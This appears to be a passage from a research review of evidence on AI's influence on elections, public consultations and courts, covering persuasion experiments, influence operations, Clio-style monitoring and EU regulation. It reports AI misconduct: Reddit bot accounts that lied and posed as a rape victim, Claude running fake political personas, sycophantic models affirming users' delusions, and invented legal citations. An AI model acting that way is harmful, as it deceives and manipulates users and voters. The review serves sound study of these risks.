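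David Altman's *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) takes the opposite view, that AI interference has already shaken elections. His evidence is even weaker. He says a fake recording of a liberal candidate may have swayed a "razor-thin" contest in Slovakia in 2023, but the winning party finished about five points ahead. He also sees "similar dynamics" in the 2016 Brexit vote, which took place years before language models could write a convincing campaign message. His forecast deserves more attention. He expects the greatest effect on citizens' initiatives, where AI could draft the law, organise signature collection and make the case to voters. Experiments have also found that people are easier to persuade on unfamiliar ballot questions than on presidential candidates.

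### How persuasion researchers respond

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) gives a reason why AI-made ads are a poor test of what the experiments measured. Tomaino and a colleague had an AI try to change people's minds, and told some of them that they were talking to a human. Those people argued back, and in doing so thought of new reasons for what they already believed. People who knew it was an AI argued less, apparently because they thought they couldn't change its mind, and this made them easier to persuade. The AI lost its advantage over a human when people couldn't reply, as with a television ad.

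Hackenburg and colleagues, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), say the question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use AI's debating ability. They never claimed that their debating results would decide elections. Velez and colleagues have the best field evidence on the question of where. In their eight-week trial, an assistant with hidden instructions to argue for a policy barely changed its users' views, mostly because the subject seldom came up.

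In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to AI's weak persuasion results in the real world than to its strong results in the laboratory. He places current systems somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional persuader, using a broad definition of persuasion that includes building relationships and winning attention. He also thinks that experiments may understate what models can do, because practical and ethical constraints limit the research.

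His main example is a covert study in which researchers in Zurich put AI-run accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In OpenAI's own test, contractors had ranked GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from that forum. In the live study, the AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. The study shows that AI persuasion has worked outside the laboratory. But people go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the accounts did not have to win their attention first. The result fits Simon's account better than Tadepalli's flat "no".

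A campaign could settle much of this with a trial, though not the obvious one. Suppose it texted a random half of its list and compared the two halves. If 1.7% reply, 15% of those have a real conversation and each conversation shifts vote choice by 5 points, the average shift across everyone texted is about 0.013 points. An 80% chance of detecting that would take, in each group,

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.0001275² ≈ 240 million people

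which is more than have ever voted in an American election. The better design, common in research on canvassing, randomises only the people who have already started talking. The bot argues for the candidate with half of them and explains how to vote to the other half. The same formula then requires about 1,570 people in each group. Vector Political's 20,000 conversations would be enough even if only one person in six answered a survey afterwards.

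This trial would still leave out everyday assistants, which people consult without being contacted by a campaign. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which popular chatbots gave a more coherent version of the Republican economic message than of the Democratic one. Its explanation is that models reproduce a message more clearly when a party presents it consistently across its campaign material, official records and the press.

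Another case study, shared with NOTUS, calls chatbots' unflattering answers a contributing factor in Tom Steyer's defeat in California's primary for governor. He spent more than $200 million of his own money and came third. The chatbots may well have hurt him, but their answers drew on much the same coverage that voters saw, and bad press would lead to both unflattering answers and lost votes. To separate the chatbots' effect from that of the coverage, researchers would need to know which voters had asked a chatbot about Steyer and what they thought of him beforehand.

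### Influence operations

AI companies also look for users running covert propaganda operations, close their accounts and publish some of what they find. OpenAI grades the reach of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company.

| Level | How far the operation's content travels |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
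| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading on any |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it |
| 6 | It provokes a policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence |

OpenAI's first report of this kind, in May 2024, covered five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and an Israeli company. None scored above 2. Tadepalli calls such operations "hilariously" ineffective and points out that some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

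That report is two and a half years old, and later ones are slightly more worrying. Most operations still reached few real people, but in February 2025 OpenAI described one from China that had placed long articles critical of the United States in Latin American news outlets, sometimes as paid content. That appears to be level 4, although buying space is easier than persuading an editor to publish an article.

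In the spring of 2025, Anthropic reported on a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake political personas for several clients. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply to a post. Nothing went viral, and the operator didn't intend it to. Over time, the accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users. The Breakout Scale would rate such an operation low because it measures how far content spreads, not how effectively it influences the people it reaches.

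An investigation can find things that a refusal test can't, as a February 2026 report from OpenAI shows. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. The model refused, which a tester would have recorded as a success. The user later returned for help editing progress reports, which suggested that colleagues had gone ahead with the campaign using other tools.

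The cases that companies publish are a skewed sample. A company sees only its own users, so an operation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers never appears in the company's reports. Investigators catch careless operators more easily than careful ones. The company also chooses which cases to publish and assesses them itself, and it benefits from appearing vigilant and from its products appearing harmless. The reports are therefore good evidence that certain methods exist, but poor evidence of how common or successful they are.

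Outside researchers have measured one operation more directly. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia before and after its operators started using AI to rewrite articles. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as the old ones. Saving labour without losing persuasiveness is a real marginal effect, even if the site had negligible influence on any election.

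### Complaints, comments and courts

The effects on public administration are easier to document because agencies and courts keep records. Schmitz and colleagues' collection of 84 surges in demand is the broadest evidence, but a few cases have better numbers.

Liang and colleagues (2025) compared how often certain words appeared in different kinds of documents before and after ChatGPT's release to estimate how much of the text was written with the help of AI. By late 2024, the estimate was about 18% of the text in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that handles disputes with banks and lenders. The method can estimate the share in a large collection but can't identify individual complaints. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that complaints probably written with AI were more likely to win some relief. That is good news for people who write poorly, but it could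 also mean that the agency's process rewards fluency, in which case people who don't use AI will fall behind.

Public consultations were receiving fake comments in bulk before generative AI. When the FCC asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, it received about 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them under invented names, using ordinary software. Two years later Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, sent 1,001 comments written by an early language model to a consultation on health insurance in Idaho, and told the officials afterwards. His comments made up more than half of the total. They were much less repetitive than the fake comments from 2017, and volunteers couldn't tell them from human ones.

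AI-assisted emails may have affected a regulatory decision in California. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase out gas heaters, after more than 20,000 people had apparently emailed to object. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the campaign behind the emails had used an AI-assisted advocacy platform, and that when the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the senders, at least three said they had not written. It is not known whether the emails changed any votes, because the industry was also lobbying the board in the usual ways. The case falls between a sincere mass campaign and a lobbyist inventing citizens, because some of the senders were real people who presumably agreed with the emails.

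The clearest damage in courts comes from invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of cases in which a court found that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It contained several hundred cases by the end of 2025. Judges catch many of the invented citations because the other side looks them up.

Mistakes are more troubling when they appear in the ruling itself. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew orders that contained serious errors, and both later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that staff in their chambers had used AI. Lawyers in the cases had noticed the errors, but a person without a lawyer might not have, so the true number of such rulings may be higher.

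A developer could have anticipated the citation problem by counting how often the model cited cases that don't exist. The 18% figure depends on the choices of millions of people and could only have come from the agency's own files.

### Watching real conversations

The best evidence of how people use AI assistants is in their conversations, which the companies that run the assistants hold and nobody should read without good reason. Anthropic has published a method called Clio for studying these conversations without people having to read most of them. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, a model labels each group, and the system discards groups that contain too few people. Analysts see the labels and totals for the remaining groups.

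In 2024 Anthropic used Clio to see how people discussed elections with Claude. These conversations made up less than 0.5% of use for most of the year and just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. Nagler's figure of 5 to 18% is much higher because he counted all political use and studied different products. The two figures would give very different estimates of exposure, so the share needs to be measured for each assistant.

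*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and two universities, applied a similar approach to a harder question, how often an assistant might leave people with less control over their own lives. It distinguished three ways this could happen: a user could come to believe something false, adopt value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. An AI grader looked for signs of each in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

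| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, at roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. In a typical severe case, the model keeps confirming a user's theory that someone is persecuting them, or writes a message to a partner that the user sends word for word. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Politics wasn't the focus, but a user who asks an assistant which party is morally right and simply adopts the answer would fit the second category.

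In ordinary use, users tended to rate the riskier conversations more favourably than others. Users had also favoured OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o in its trial, which is why it passed. Among conversations that users had rated, the riskier kind became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model, the users or the subjects discussed had changed.

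A sample this large can reveal things that no test before release could. A tester would probably miss something a model does in one conversation in 100,000, but a sample of 1.5 million should contain about fifteen examples. Real users also make requests that no tester thought of, and they aren't evaluating the model.

The method has limits that matter for politics. The figures count conversations with the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. They also come from one company studying its own product. To protect privacy, the method discards groups with few people, which also removes the conversations of a small circle planning to seize power. To find those people, a company has to search for abuse directly and read the results, which is how the influence operations were found.

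Incident reports come from outside the companies and are much patchier. A few months before the 2024 presidential vote, Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* counted the examples in several public trackers of AI election content, and four of them held fewer than 100 each. A Purdue University tracker that also included posts by ordinary users held just under 500, going back to 2017. Volunteers and journalists notice and record what is striking or famous. A database like this can show that something has happened, but a rise in its entries may only mean that more people are looking.

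The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days. The definition of a serious incident covers deaths, damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but it doesn't mention elections. If a provider found that its assistant had given a million people the wrong polling date, it would have to report this only if the error counted as a breach of fundamental rights.

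### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act explicitly requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year whether their services could harm "civic discourse and electoral processes", among other things. They must reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The law covers the service as people use it, including its design and recommendations, so in principle it covers deployment risks that the AI Act, which focuses on model capabilities, tends to miss.

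The duties that the EU's Digital Services Act places on very large services apply to platforms, where users publish things to the public, and to search engines. A chatbot is not obviously either. ChatGPT came closest to qualifying, through its search feature. OpenAI reported that the feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025, more than two and a half times the threshold. The Commission began considering whether to designate it as a very large search engine, and was still considering this in early 2026. Designation isn't automatic, and the duties start four months after it.

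The case is simpler when a chatbot is part of a service that the Commission has already designated. X is such a service, and in January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok, mainly because people had used it to make sexual images of real people. One question was whether X had carried out a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions, as the law requires for any change likely to have a critical impact on a platform's risks. This requirement amounts to a legal duty to evaluate a chatbot before deployment, in the particular product and for its actual users, whether or not the model is among the most advanced.

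The quality of the platforms' assessments so far is less encouraging. In 2025, a coalition of civil society groups complained that in the first round, companies had focused on what users post and said little about how their own design choices create risk. The companies also described their safeguards at length but gave few figures to show whether the safeguards worked. A similar assessment of a chatbot might list its election pop-ups but omit how many voters clicked on them.

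The assessments have been more useful as evidence than as forecasts, because each one commits a company to a written account that officials can compare with events. The law's data-access provisions may prove even more useful. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from designated services to study these risks. If a large chatbot came under the law, researchers could request data on how often it discussed an election and which sources it cited, instead of building their own assistant as Velez's team did.

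#### Findings that come too late

The platforms finished their first assessments in late summer 2023, but the public could not read them until November 2024, after Europeans had elected a new parliament. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, eleven days after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election. Romania had to hold the election again, though an investigation can still lead to better safeguards for the next one.

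How much a delay matters depends on whether the harm can be undone. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and a clerk can correct a wrong citation. An agency that has approved a rule after reading fake comments can reopen it, though that takes extra work. A voter who missed a registration deadline can't vote in that election, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model.

Some monitoring misses the problem. The Zurich researchers' accounts argued with people on Reddit for about four months, and the forum's moderators found out because the researchers told them.
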